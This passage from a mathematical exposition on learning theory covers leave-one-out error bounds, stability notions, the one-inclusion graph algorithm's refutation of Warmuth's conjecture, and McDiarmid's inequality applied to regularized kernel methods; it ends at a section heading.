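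The empirical error differs from the leave-one-out error by the average change in loss at the deleted examples, so its bound depends on the pointwise hypothesis stability, written β_pt here. Using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² and boundedness, Devroye and Wagner derived

E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ 2E[(R − R_loo)²] + 2Mβ_pt.

The last term is necessary because, for the nearest-neighbour rule, the first term on the right is at most 7/n and the empirical error is always zero.

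Bousquet and Elisseeff expand the square for the empirical error directly and get M²/(2n) plus 3M times the expected change at Zᵢ when another example replaces it. They then split the replacement into two deletions and bound each by β_pt, which leads to

R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 12Mnβ_pt)/(2nδ)).

The second of these bounds is not justified. It compares training on S∖i with training on S∖i plus a new example, and neither training set contains Zᵢ. The expected difference is therefore β₁, so the sum should be β_pt + β₁ instead of 2β_pt. In 2005 Elisseeff and colleagues changed the definition of pointwise stability from deletion to replacement, to correct a mistake that they credit Poggio and co-authors with pointing out. Under the new definition the split is unnecessary, and the expansion gives a constant of 6. They keep 12, which is valid but larger than necessary.

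### Algorithms that minimize the training error

Many algorithms choose the predictor with the fewest training errors from a fixed class. Hypothesis stability can fail for these algorithms in ordinary situations. For example, if the class contains two very different predictors with almost equal risks, adding one training example may switch the choice from one to the other. This changes the loss at many fresh points but barely changes the risk.

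Kearns and Ron wanted a guarantee that leave-one-out is not much worse than the training error even for such algorithms, and called it a sanity-check bound. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Their theorem states that for every algorithm that minimizes the training error over the class, with probability at least 1−δ,

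|R_loo − R| ≤ (8/δ)·√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n).

The dependence on δ is 1/δ, a higher power than Chebyshev's 1/√δ, and it comes from one half of the proof only.

The other half shows that R_loo rarely falls far below the risk. If the predictor trained on the whole sample gets Zᵢ wrong, then so does the predictor trained without Zᵢ. Otherwise the latter would make fewer errors on the whole sample than the supposed minimizer. To see this, let e be the number of errors of the full-sample predictor, one of which is Zᵢ. It makes e − 1 errors on the remaining examples, so the predictor trained on those makes at most e − 1 there, and none at Zᵢ. Hence R_loo is never below the training error. A theorem of Vapnik in turn keeps the training error close to the risk for every predictor in the class at once, within

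2√((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1−δ. This direction therefore depends on δ only through a logarithm.

For the direction in which R_loo is too high, Kearns and Ron use only its mean. The risks after training on n and on n−1 examples are both close to the best in the class, so the mean of R_loo − R is at most some small μ. The first half of the proof shows that R_loo − R is at least −τ except with a small probability α, and it is never below −1. If R_loo − R exceeds t with probability δ, then its mean is at least δt − τ − α, and so

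t ≤ (μ + τ + α)/δ.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the first power of the deviation. If a variable has a small mean and is rarely far below zero, it cannot often be far above zero, but a small mean alone does not rule out rare large values.

The sanity-check bound is numerically weak. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 17.7, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 620 million examples. Vapnik's bound for the training error is 0.19 in the same setting and rises only to 0.20 at δ = 0.000001. Kearns and Ron say they wanted to understand the qualitative behaviour of leave-one-out and expect that the constants can be improved.

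If some predictor in the class makes no errors, the bound depends on a lower power of 1/δ. Every training-error minimizer is then close to that perfect predictor, so two minimizers trained on nearly the same sample are close to each other. Hypothesis stability therefore holds in this case, and Devroye and Wagner's theorem gives a deviation of order √(d·ln(n/d)/(nδ)).

The 1/δ argument also applies beyond exact minimization. Kearns and Ron use it for randomized algorithms that choose each predictor with a probability that decreases exponentially with its number of training errors. They also use it for linear regression with squared error, where a closed formula gives the leave-one-out error without having to train n times.

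### Exponential bounds for larger test sets

Leave-one-out is an extreme case of k-fold cross-validation, which divides the sample into k equal parts, tests on each part the predictor trained on the others, and averages the results. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser*, derives bounds for the whole family, again for training-error minimizers and with losses between 0 and 1. If each test set contains a fraction p of the sample, the probability of a deviation of at least ε is at most

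5(2n(1−p) + 1)^(4d/(1−p))·exp(−nε²/25) + exp(−2npε²/25).

Both terms fall exponentially when the test sets are large. But for leave-one-out, np = 1, and the second term is exp(−2ε²/25), which stays above 0.92 for every ε up to 1, regardless of n. This is because the proof treats the average over test sets as no better concentrated than the result on a single one, and a single test example gives very little information. Even for large test sets, the first term can make the bound vacuous. With ten folds, d = 10 and n = 10,000, that term exceeds 1 for every ε up to 1.

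For small test sets Cornec splits the two directions as Kearns and Ron do. The probability that the risk exceeds R_loo by ε is at most (2n+1)^(4d)·exp(−nε²). Solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

R ≤ R_loo + √((4d·ln(2n+1) + ln(1/δ))/n).

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the added term is 0.200 at δ = 0.05 and 0.202 at δ = 0.000001. The leave-one-out error plus this term therefore gives an upper bound on the predictor's true error with a logarithmic dependence on δ. The proof starts from the bound for the training error, and the only property of R_loo it uses is that R_loo is at least as large as the training error.

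In the opposite direction, the bound on the probability contains a term of order (1/ε)·√(d·ln n/n), so the deviation is again proportional to 1/δ. Cornec derives this bound by applying Markov's inequality to the positive part of a mean-zero variable, whose positive and negative parts are equal on average. So thirteen years after the first report on sanity-check bounds, the leave-one-out error for this class had an exponential bound in only one direction.

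A companion article, Cornec's (2010) *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors*, replaces the VC dimension with stability. Cornec assumes that a large change in the predictor has small probability, instead of limiting the average change. The general theorem contains the term 2·exp(−2npε²), which for leave-one-out never falls below 0.27 on the relevant range of ε. Cornec obtains an exponential bound for leave-one-out only when the change is small at every test point. The method does not cover conditions on the first moment of the change, such as hypothesis stability. Cornec notes that earlier authors had derived only polynomial bounds from these conditions.

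### Mean-square stability

Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii introduced mean-square stability in 2011 to explain why averaging over folds helps. The estimate of a predictor's risk from a single fold of n/k test examples has variance at most M²k/(4n). Averaging k such estimates cannot increase the variance, but correlations between them might keep it from falling much. For leave-one-out, where k = n, the single-fold bound is M²/4, which is useless because it does not shrink as n grows.

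Mean-square stability limits these correlations. For sufficiently stable algorithms, averaging over k folds reduces the variance of the difference between the cross-validation estimate and the true error by a factor close to k compared with a single fold, as if the folds were independent. Mean-square stability is weaker than most other notions of stability, and regularized least squares and bounded support vector regression satisfy it. With ten folds, 10,000 examples and M = 1, the standard deviation falls from at most 0.016 for a single fold to about 0.005.

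For leave-one-out itself, mean-square stability does not automatically improve on the bound from hypothesis stability. Consider the change in R − R_loo when a new example replaces Zᵢ. The root mean square change in the risk is at most 2β₂. The losses on the other n−1 examples each change by at most 2β₂ in the same sense, if one ignores the difference between sample sizes n and n−1. The loss on the replaced example changes by at most M and has weight 1/n. The total is at most 4β₂ + M/n, and the Efron–Stein inequality gives

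Var(R − R_loo) ≤ (n/2)·(4β₂ + M/n)² = M²/(2n) + 4Mβ₂ + 8nβ₂².

Since β₂ ≥ β₁, this bound is never smaller than the one from the direct expansion, M²/(2n) + 3Mβ₁. For five nearest neighbours with 10,000 examples, β₂² can be as large as 0.00036, and the last term alone may reach 28, although the variance cannot exceed 1. The direct expansion gives a bound of 0.0011.

A factor of k in the variance narrows Chebyshev's bound by √k at every δ, but the factor 1/√δ remains.

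## Average stability cannot rule out polynomial tails

For the leave-one-out error, the factor 1/√δ in Chebyshev's inequality can be unavoidable. The majority rule on fair coin flips has a gap of 1/2 on every balanced sample, and the probability of such a sample decreases only as 1/√n. This rule's hypothesis stability β₁ is of order 1/√n, but even a β₁ of order 1/n, which nearest-neighbour rules with a fixed number of neighbours reach, is not enough to rule out polynomial tails.

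### A rule that fails on one sample in n

In this artificial illustration, each example has a number drawn uniformly from [0, 1) and the label "yes". The algorithm sums the numbers in its training sample and keeps the fractional part, a hash that does not depend on the order of the examples. If the hash is below q, the algorithm returns a predictor that always answers "no". Otherwise, it returns one that always answers "yes". The risk is therefore 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1−q at every sample size.

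Deleting an example subtracts a uniform number from the sum, so the hash of S∖i is independent of the hash of S. The loss at a fresh point changes when exactly one of the two hashes is below q, which gives

β₁ = 2q(1−q).

Suppose the hash of the full sample is below q, so the predictor is always wrong and its risk is 1. The leave-one-out error averages over n shortened samples, each with its own hash, which is below q only with probability q. The leave-one-out error is therefore close to q, far below the true risk.

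With q = 1/n, β₁ is just under 2/n, which is lower than the estimate of 3.57/n for five nearest neighbours, but a gap close to 1 still occurs with probability 1/n. Under an exponential bound, the probability of such a gap would be at most about exp(−cn) for some constant c. For n = 10,000, the actual probability is 0.0001, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for 10,000 independent test examples puts the probability of a gap of even 1/2 below 2·exp(−5000). Making q smaller also makes β₁ smaller, and the probability of a gap near 1 remains about β₁/2. A condition on β₁ alone therefore gives an exponential tail only if β₁ is exponentially small.

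The Chebyshev bound for the leave-one-out error has the right order in this example. For n ≥ 3, the hashes of any two shortened samples are independent conditional on the hash of the full sample, so the expected square of R − R_loo is exactly q(1−q)(1 + 1/n). The general bound on this expected square is 1/(2n) + 6q(1−q). With q = 1/n, the exact value is about 1/n and the bound is about 6.5/n. At δ = q, Chebyshev's inequality with the general bound therefore gives a deviation of about 2.5, while the true deviation is about 1.

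This comparison covers only gaps for which the bound is vacuous, but a variation on the rule covers smaller ones. Suppose a share t of the population is marked, and only marked examples count towards the sum. The trained predictor errs at a point x only if x is marked and adding its number to the sum would give a fractional part below q. Its risk is tq for every sample. But testing on a deleted marked example adds its number back, which restores the full sample's sum. The leave-one-out predictors therefore err on all the marked examples if the fractional part of that sum is below q, and on none of them otherwise. So with probability q, the leave-one-out error equals the share of marked examples in the sample, which is about t.

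A deletion matters only if the deleted example and the fresh point are both marked, so β₁ = 2t²q(1−q). For small q, the gap is about √(β₁/(2q)). At δ = q and large n, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of about √(3β₁/q). The gap and this bound differ by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, regardless of q, so no argument based only on β₁ and M can improve the exponent in 1/√δ.

With t = 0.2, q = 0.01 and n = 10,000, for example, β₁ is 0.0008, the same as the estimate for 25 nearest neighbours, and the general bound at δ = 0.01 is 0.49 for both algorithms. The invented rule has a gap of about 0.2 with probability 0.01. Devroye and Wagner showed that nearest-neighbour rules satisfy exponential bounds, so for them the power of 1/δ in the general bound comes from the proof. Hypothesis stability therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. With the 0–1 loss, β₁ determines the higher Lq coefficients,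 so they cannot be used to distinguish them either.

The problem has long been known. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) note in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that some people credit the first theoretical analysis of the leave-one-out argument to Lunts and Brailovsky in 1967. They saw that the argument gives sharp bounds on the expected risk but not necessarily a low variance, related the variance to the algorithm's stability, and gave an example in which the prediction error varies a lot even though the leave-one-out error is small. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked whether, for most classification algorithms of practical interest, a small leave-one-out error still implies a small risk with high probability. A rule built around a hash is weak evidence on that question. The one-inclusion graph algorithm is a better test, because it was for many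 years the most natural candidate for an optimal method of learning a classifier.

### The one-inclusion graph algorithm

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this algorithm in 1988. It assumes that the labels come without noise from an unknown function in a known class of VC dimension d. Given n labelled points and a new point x, the algorithm lists every way in which functions in the class can label all n+1 points. These labelings are the vertices of a graph, and an edge joins two of them if they differ at exactly one point. The algorithm gives every edge a direction without using the training labels. At most two of the labelings agree with the n known labels. If only one does, the algorithm predicts the label it gives x. If two do, they differ only at x, so an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the label that x has in the labeling the edge points to.

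Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, explains the accuracy of this method by counting arrows. Let v be the true labeling of the n+1 points, and suppose each label is hidden in turn. The algorithm gets the i-th label wrong exactly when v has an edge to a labeling that differs from it at point i and the arrow on that edge points away from v. The number of mistakes is therefore the out-degree of v, the number of arrows leaving it. Every edge adds one mistake to one of its two endpoints, so a good choice of arrows spreads the mistakes evenly. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that some choice of arrows always gives every vertex an out-degree of at most d.

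Dughmi illustrates the difference this makes with points in the plane that are labeled positive if they lie inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. Many rectangles fit the known labels, and an algorithm that picks one arbitrarily can get every hidden label wrong. If it always picks the smallest one, hiding a label changes the rectangle only when the hidden point is the only point on one of its four sides, so the algorithm makes at most four mistakes, however many points there are.

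The bound on the risk follows from the identity for the mean of the leave-one-out error. On every set of n+1 points, the leave-one-out error is at most d/(n+1). Its mean is the expected risk after training on n points, so

E[R(S)] ≤ d/(n+1).

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that this bound is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1. Since the risk is never negative, Markov's inequality adds that, with probability at least 1−δ,

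R(S) ≤ d/((n+1)δ).

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound on the mean is 0.001. Markov's inequality then gives a bound of 0.02 at δ = 0.05 and 1 at δ = 0.001.

The algorithm is also stable on average. Deleting a training point can change the loss at a fresh point only if the predictor errs there before or after the deletion, so β₁ is at most d/(n+1) + d/n, which is less than 2d/n. The algorithm's leave-one-out error is small on every sample, so any heavy tail in the gap between risk and leave-one-out error must come from the risk.

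### Warmuth's conjecture

The simplest approach in this noise-free setting is to choose any function in the class that fits all the examples. With probability at least 1−δ, its risk is at most of order (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. No algorithm can guarantee a risk of smaller order than (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which lacks the factor ln(n/d). In *The Optimal PAC Algorithm*, Warmuth (2004) asked whether some algorithm attains this order and conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm does. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with probability at least 1−δ.)

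The conjecture was plausible because the bound on the mean already lacks the factor ln(n/d). Simon (2015) still listed the conjecture as open. Soon afterwards Hanneke built on Simon's work and reached the optimal order with a different method, a recursive majority vote. The constant in Hanneke's bound was fairly large, so a proof of Warmuth's conjecture would still have been valuable.

Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted the conjecture. For most classes of practical interest, they constructed versions of the algorithm whose expected risk has the optimal order but whose tail is no better than Markov's inequality guarantees. Their expected risk is lower than the standard bound for an arbitrary function that fits the data. At small δ, however, they can do far worse than such a function, because its risk bound depends only logarithmically on δ.

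### Concentrating the mistakes on a few samples

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the construction with the class of functions that equal 1 on at most one point, which has VC dimension 1. Let the true function be the zero function, which is 0 everywhere, and let the data be uniform on the points 1, 2, …, 2n. Every training label is then 0, and for an unseen point x the algorithm has to choose between the zero function and the indicator of x.

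On any set of n+1 points, the graph is a star with the zero function at its centre. An out-degree of 1 allows one arrow to leave the centre, so for each set the algorithm may choose one point to mislabel when that point is the test point and the other n are the training sample. The expected risk is at most 1/(n+1) whichever point it chooses, but the tail depends on how the choices for different sets are related.

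Random choices give a light tail. A training sample of n distinct points has n possible extensions by one unseen point, and the chance that at least t of them lead to a mistake is below 1/t!. With n = 10,000, fewer than one sample in 40,000 would have a risk of 0.0004 or more. For a heavy tail, the choices have to be coordinated so that nearly all the mistakes fall on a few training samples.

The difficulty is that two bad samples may share an extension. If they differ in a single point, both are contained in one set of n+1 points, and that set allows only one mistake. Aden-Ali and colleagues avoid such conflicts with error-correcting codes that Varshamov and Tenengolts introduced in 1965. The codes group samples by the remainder when the sum of the numbers of the n training points is divided by 2n+1. Swapping one point for another changes this sum by a nonzero amount smaller than 2n in absolute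 value, so it changes the remainder, and samples with the same remainder therefore never conflict.

For n = 2 there are four points and six possible training pairs. In the table, the bad pairs are those with remainder 0.

| Training points | Sum | Remainder after division by 5 | Predictions for the two unseen points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 1, 1 |
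| 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3, 4 | 7 | 2 | 0, 0 |

Each set of three points contains exactly one of the two bad pairs, so it leads to exactly one mistake, as the out-degree allows. Yet four of the six pairs give a perfect predictor, and the other two give a predictor that is wrong at every unseen point.

In general there are 2n+1 possible remainders, so the most common one occurs in at least a fraction 1/(2n+1) of the samples. On those samples the algorithm labels every unseen point 1 and has a risk of at least 1/2. A real training sample may repeat points, but the construction works separately for each number of distinct points. With n = 10,000, the expected risk is below 0.0001, and the risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 0.00005. The remainder serves the same purpose as the fractional part in the invented rule. It is a symmetric hash of the sample, and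 changing one example scrambles it.

To get other values of δ, Aden-Ali and colleagues combine about 4δn remainders. This produces more bad samples, but the mistakes are spread across them, so each is less bad. The general theorem applies to any class on a countable set of points that has star sets of every size. A set of n points is a star set if some function in the class has n companions that each disagree with it at exactly one of the points, with a different point for each companion. Intervals on the line have star sets of every size because a tiny interval can pick out any single point. Half-planes do too, because a straight line can cut off any one of n points on a circle.

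The theorem states that for every δ between a constant times d/n and another constant, there are a version of the algorithm with out-degree of order d, a distribution and a true function for which

R(S) ≥ c·d/(nδ)

with probability at least δ. The proof gives c = 1/16. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the risk is then at least 0.06 on one sample in a thousand, whereas (d + ln(1/δ))/n is 0.0017.

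The theorem in the 2022 preprint has "at least 1−δ" where it should have "at least δ". This must be a misprint, since a risk of order d/(nδ) on almost every sample would contradict the bound on the mean when δ is small. The preprint's own proof gives probability at least δ, and the conference version by Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) states the theorem with that probability.

### What the refutation covers

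The theorem concerns some ways of placing the arrows, and Aden-Ali and colleagues choose both the arrows and the distribution to suit a given n and δ. It does not show that every one-inclusion algorithm has a heavy tail. For the single-point indicators, a good choice is to point every arrow at the zero function, so that the algorithm predicts 0 until it has seen a label of 1. If the true function is the indicator of a point with probability p, the risk is p as long as that point is missing from the sample, and 0 afterwards. The point is missing with probability (1−p)ⁿ ≤ exp(−np). Hence, with probability at least 1−δ,

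R(S) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.00005, this is 0.001, compared with a risk of 1/2 for the bad arrows. Both versions have out-degree at most 1 and satisfy the same bound on the mean.

This good choice and the choice of the smallest rectangle are both cases of the closure algorithm, which always predicts with the smallest set in the class that contains the positive examples. The closure algorithm attains the optimal order for every class that contains the intersection of any two of its sets, and Warmuth had pointed out that it corresponds to particular ways of placing the arrows. But the known proofs that good arrows exist control only the out-degree, and it is unclear whether they lead to these placements. A proof of a logarithmic dependence has to use some property of the arrows in addition to their out-degree.

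Restricting δ to values above a constant times d/n loses little. Around that threshold, Markov's bound reaches 1, the bad risk is already constant in n, and the Chebyshev bound for the leave-one-out error, with β₁ of order d/n, is also of constant order. So a second algorithm, much less artificial than the hash rule, shows that hypothesis stability of order 1/n is compatible with large gaps that occur with probability of order 1/n.

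It is less clear how far this answers the question Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked. The algorithm was a serious candidate for optimality, but arrows based on remainders would have to be chosen deliberately. Aden-Ali and colleagues point to work on stable compression schemes, where the leave-one-out argument does give sharp high-probability bounds under additional stability assumptions, and they place their own construction at the opposite extreme.

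Later work has not overturned the refutation. In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) restore the optimal order by combining one-inclusion predictors trained on increasingly long parts of the sample. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) extend the approach to noisy labels and note that a good choice of arrows does not by itself give the best dependence on δ. In *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, Gao and Qian (November 2026) give an optimal leave-one-out bound for real-valued predictions. The bound holds on every fixed sample, but it applies to the leave-one-out loss, not the tail of the risk.

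### Why a bounded loss does not help

The losses in these examples lie between 0 and 1, but Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the risk of a trained predictor is a function of the whole sample, not an average of independent losses. If changing one training example can turn a perfect predictor into one that errs at half of all points, the bound on the loss caps the risk but does not limit how often the bad predictor occurs.

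Other methods with good leave-one-out bounds have the same weakness, or a worse one. One of them, used with squared loss, takes a weighted average of K predictors with values in [0, 1]. Each predictor's weight is proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is its total loss on the sample and T is the temperature. *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) proves that for T ≥ 4 the expected risk of this average exceeds the risk of the best single predictor by at most T·ln(K)/(n+1), which is the optimal order when T is constant.

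Their proof also uses a leave-one-out inequality that holds on every fixed sample. Removing an example shifts weight towards the predictors that did badly on it, which tends to increase the loss of the averaged prediction on that example. But because the squared loss is curved, the averaged prediction has a lower loss than the individual predictions have on average. At a high enough temperature, this gain outweighs the effect of the shift.

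Although its mean excess risk is optimal, the method is suboptimal in probability at every temperature. Lecué and Mendelson showed in 2013 that for temperatures up to about √n/ln n, the excess risk can exceed the optimal order with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues give examples for higher temperatures in which the excess risk is at least 1/(4√n) on every sample, while the optimal order is at most ln(n)/n.

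At a constant temperature, the excess risk is small on average but too large on a fixed fraction of samples. Markov's inequality would rule this out if the excess risk were nonnegative. But the excess is measured against the best single predictor, and it can be negative because a weighted average may beat every predictor in it. Gains on some samples can then offset losses on others, so the leave-one-out argument does not give even a 1/δ dependence for this method.

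## Uniform stability and the bounded differences inequality

In the examples with polynomial tails, changing one training example can turn a perfect predictor into one that errs on at least half of all points. Uniform stability rules this out by limiting the change in loss to β in every case. Bousquet and Elisseeff combined this condition with McDiarmid's 1989 inequality to obtain a bound on R − R_loo that depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ).

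### McDiarmid's inequality

A function F of n inputs has bounded differences c₁, …, cₙ if changing the i-th input alone never moves its value by more than cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. If the inputs are independent random variables, then for every ε > 0

P(F(S) − E[F(S)] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The same bound holds for the lower tail, because −F has the same bounded differences. The mean of n values in [0,1] has cᵢ = 1/n, which gives Hoeffding's inequality, but F need not be a sum. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* gives the example of the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points of a random graph so that linked points differ. Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987 that, for a graph with n points, this number is within order √n of its mean with high probability, although nobody knew the mean at the time. McDiarmid's inequality gives a short proof of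 this. The inequality bounds only the distance from the mean, so finding the mean requires a separate argument.

The proof conditions on the examples one at a time and uses the same differences Dᵢ as the proof of the Efron–Stein inequality. These differences add up to F(S) − E[F(S)], and each has mean zero given the earlier examples.

Next we show that, given the earlier examples, Dᵢ lies in an interval of length cᵢ. Fix Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁ and compare the averages of F over the later examples for two possible values of Zᵢ. Since the examples are independent, the later ones have the same distribution in both cases, so we can compare the two averages outcome by outcome. For every outcome the values of F differ by at most cᵢ, so the averages do too. This is the only step of the proof that requires independence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) gives the step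 in full.

A variable with mean zero in an interval of length cᵢ is sub-Gaussian with scale cᵢ/2, as shown earlier, so

E[exp(λDᵢ) | Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁] ≤ exp(λ²cᵢ²/8).

It remains to multiply these bounds together. Condition on the first n−1 examples. The differences D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁ are then fixed, and averaging over the last example contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²cₙ²/8). Repeating this for example n−1, then n−2 and so on gives

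E[exp(λ(F(S) − E[F(S)]))] ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8).

F(S) is therefore sub-Gaussian with s² = ¼Σcᵢ², and the Chernoff bound completes the proof. The factors are dependent, unlike those in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, but each has an upper bound that holds whatever the values of the earlier factors.

### Worst-case changes in place of average ones

The Efron–Stein inequality requires only the mean squares of the same differences. Lugosi's *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004) uses it to derive Var F(S) ≤ ½Σcᵢ² for a function with bounded differences. The constant can be improved to ¼, because a variable in an interval of length cᵢ has variance at most cᵢ²/4. With this constant, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the deviation by ½√(Σcᵢ²/δ), while McDiarmid's two-sided bound is √(½·ln(2/δ)·Σcᵢ²). Both bounds follow from the same assumption, so the factor 1/√δ is an artifact of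 the proof for any function with bounded differences.

The worst-case assumption makes the exponential tail possible. The function exp(λDᵢ) gives great weight to rare large values of Dᵢ, which a small mean square does not rule out. The hash rule from the previous section has risk 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. If q = 1/n², the variance of the risk is at most 1/n by the Efron–Stein inequality. But replacing one example can change the risk from 0 to 1, so cᵢ = 1 for every i, and McDiarmid's bound is exp(−2ε²/n). For n = 10,000, this bound is above 0.999 for every deviation ε up to 1.

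Zhao points out that the proof only requires Dᵢ to lie in a short interval. This is a weaker condition than bounded differences, because a change in Zᵢ may have a large effect for some values of the later examples but a small effect on average over them. For the hash rule, the conditional probability of a bad hash stays at q until every uniform number in the sum is known, so D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁ are all zero and all the variation comes from the last example. The bound improves to exp(−2ε²), but this is still at least 0.13 for deviations up to 1 and does not shrink as n grows.

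### The bound for the leave-one-out error

To apply McDiarmid's inequality to R − R_loo, replace Zᵢ with a new example and follow the effect on each term. The risk moves by at most 2β, the limit for any replacement. The leave-one-out error contains n losses. In n−1 of them Zᵢ belongs to the training set, and each of these losses moves by at most 2β. The remaining one is the loss at Zᵢ itself. Its predictor never saw Zᵢ and stays the same, but the test point changes, so this loss can move by as much as M. It has weight 1/n in the average. Altogether R − R_loo moves by at most

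4β + M/n.

The mean of R − R_loo is at most β_err, and therefore at most β. Setting McDiarmid's bound equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

R ≤ R_loo + β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The same deviation holds in the opposite direction, and replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) makes both hold at once.

One detail of the published proof needs a correction. The leave-one-out predictors are trained on n−1 examples, so their stability coefficient is the one for sample size n−1. Bousquet and Elisseeff replace it with the coefficient for n, which is no larger under their assumption that β does not increase with the sample size. The theorem is correct if β stands for the coefficient for n−1. When β is proportional to 1/n, the two coefficients differ by one part in ten thousand at n = 10,000.

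The usefulness of the exponential bound depends on nβ. If β = 1/n and M = 1, the deviation for 10,000 examples is 0.061 at δ = 0.05 and 0.13 at δ = 0.000001. The Chebyshev bound gives 0.084 and 18.7 for the same values of β and δ. If β is instead 1/√n = 0.01, the exponential bound at δ = 0.05 is 4.9, and more data barely reduces it because the term 4nβ/√(2n) stays constant. β therefore has to fall faster than 1/√n for the bound to approach zero.

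Uniform stability also removes the need for a separate condition on the empirical error. It covers every test point, including the deleted example, so each loss in R_emp is within β of the corresponding loss in R_loo, and the two estimates are within β of each other on every sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore obtain the same bound for the empirical error with 2β in place of the first β. An algorithm with small β cannot fit its training labels perfectly unless it also predicts well on new cases. As they note, such an algorithm must make a significant number of training errors when the labels are noisy, unlike algorithms that simply minimize the training error.

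### Regularized learning in a kernel space

Many algorithms accept training errors in exchange for a simpler predictor. They choose the function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(f, Zⱼ) + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Support vector machines and regularized least squares have this form. The functions come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space built from a similarity function k(x, x′), the kernel. The property that matters here is that a function with a small norm has small values everywhere: if k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x, then |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖. Suppose also that the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction. Then

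β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

The proof uses the curvature of the penalty. Let f minimize the full objective and let f′ minimize the objective without the i-th loss, and write d = ‖f − f′‖. Because the losses are convex and the penalty is λ times a squared norm, moving a distance d away from the minimizer raises either objective by at least λd². So the full objective is at least λd² higher at f′ than at f, and the reduced objective is at least λd² higher at f than at f′. When we add these two inequalities, everything cancels except the i-th loss, which leaves

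2λd² ≤ (1/n)·(ℓ(f′, Zᵢ) − ℓ(f, Zᵢ)) ≤ σκd/n.

Hence d ≤ σκ/(2λn). At any test point, the prediction changes by at most κd, so the loss changes by at most σκd ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn), which is the stated bound.

The reduced objective in this argument gives each remaining example weight 1/n. If the algorithm instead averages over the n−1 remaining examples with the same λ, a similar calculation bounds β by about σ²κ²/(λn), which is twice as large. The bound on R − R_loo hardly changes, because only its separate β term doubles. Replacing an example leaves the sample size unchanged, and for that case Rosasco and Poggio (2011) prove directly in *Stability of Tikhonov Regularization* that γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn), the same value as the 2β used above.

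Regularized least squares with responses in [0, B] also qualifies, with σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ). This σ depends on λ because the slope of the squared loss depends on the size of the predictions, and the only general limit on their size is κB/√λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff's example uses σ = 2B, which is right only if the predictions also stay within [0, B]. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the general value makes β about 17 times as large as σ = 2B does.

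A relative entropy penalty also gives stability. Suppose the algorithm outputs a probability distribution over predictors, and the penalty is λ times the relative entropy between that distribution and a fixed one. Then β ≤ M²/(λn) for the average loss under the output distribution. The minimizer gives each predictor a weight proportional to exp(−L/(λn)) times its weight under the fixed distribution, where L is its total loss. These are the exponential weights of the previous section with temperature T = λn, so β ≤ M²/T. At a constant temperature this bound on β does not shrink as n grows, and a useful generalization bound requires T to grow faster than √n.

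For kernel methods, the equivalent requirement is that λ stays well above 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledge that no theory guarantees this in practice. With a fixed λ, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, but Rosasco and Poggio observe that the set of available functions also stays fixed, whereas one would like to allow more complicated functions as data accumulate. The standard way to balance fit against stability is to set λ proportional to 1/√n, but the exponential bound then stops shrinking as n grows.

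### Losses without uniform stability

With the 0–1 loss, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 for every classifier whose predictions depend on the training data. With β = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the deviation is about 490.

Regression with unbounded responses is another failure that Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári point out. Consider an algorithm that predicts the same number a for every case and chooses a to minimize the average squared error plus λa². Its prediction is ȳ/(1+λ), where ȳ is the average response. Deleting an example with response y moves the prediction by

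|y − ȳ|/((n−1)(1+λ)),

which has no upper limit if y has none. Large responses may be extremely rare, but uniform stability takes no account of probabilities. With the absolute error instead of the squared one, σ = 1 and the convexity argument still gives a finite β. McDiarmid's inequality fails anyway, because M is infinite and the loss at the replaced example can change by any amount. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári mention the option of treating samples with only small examples separately, but find that this introduces artifacts of its own.

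### The margin loss

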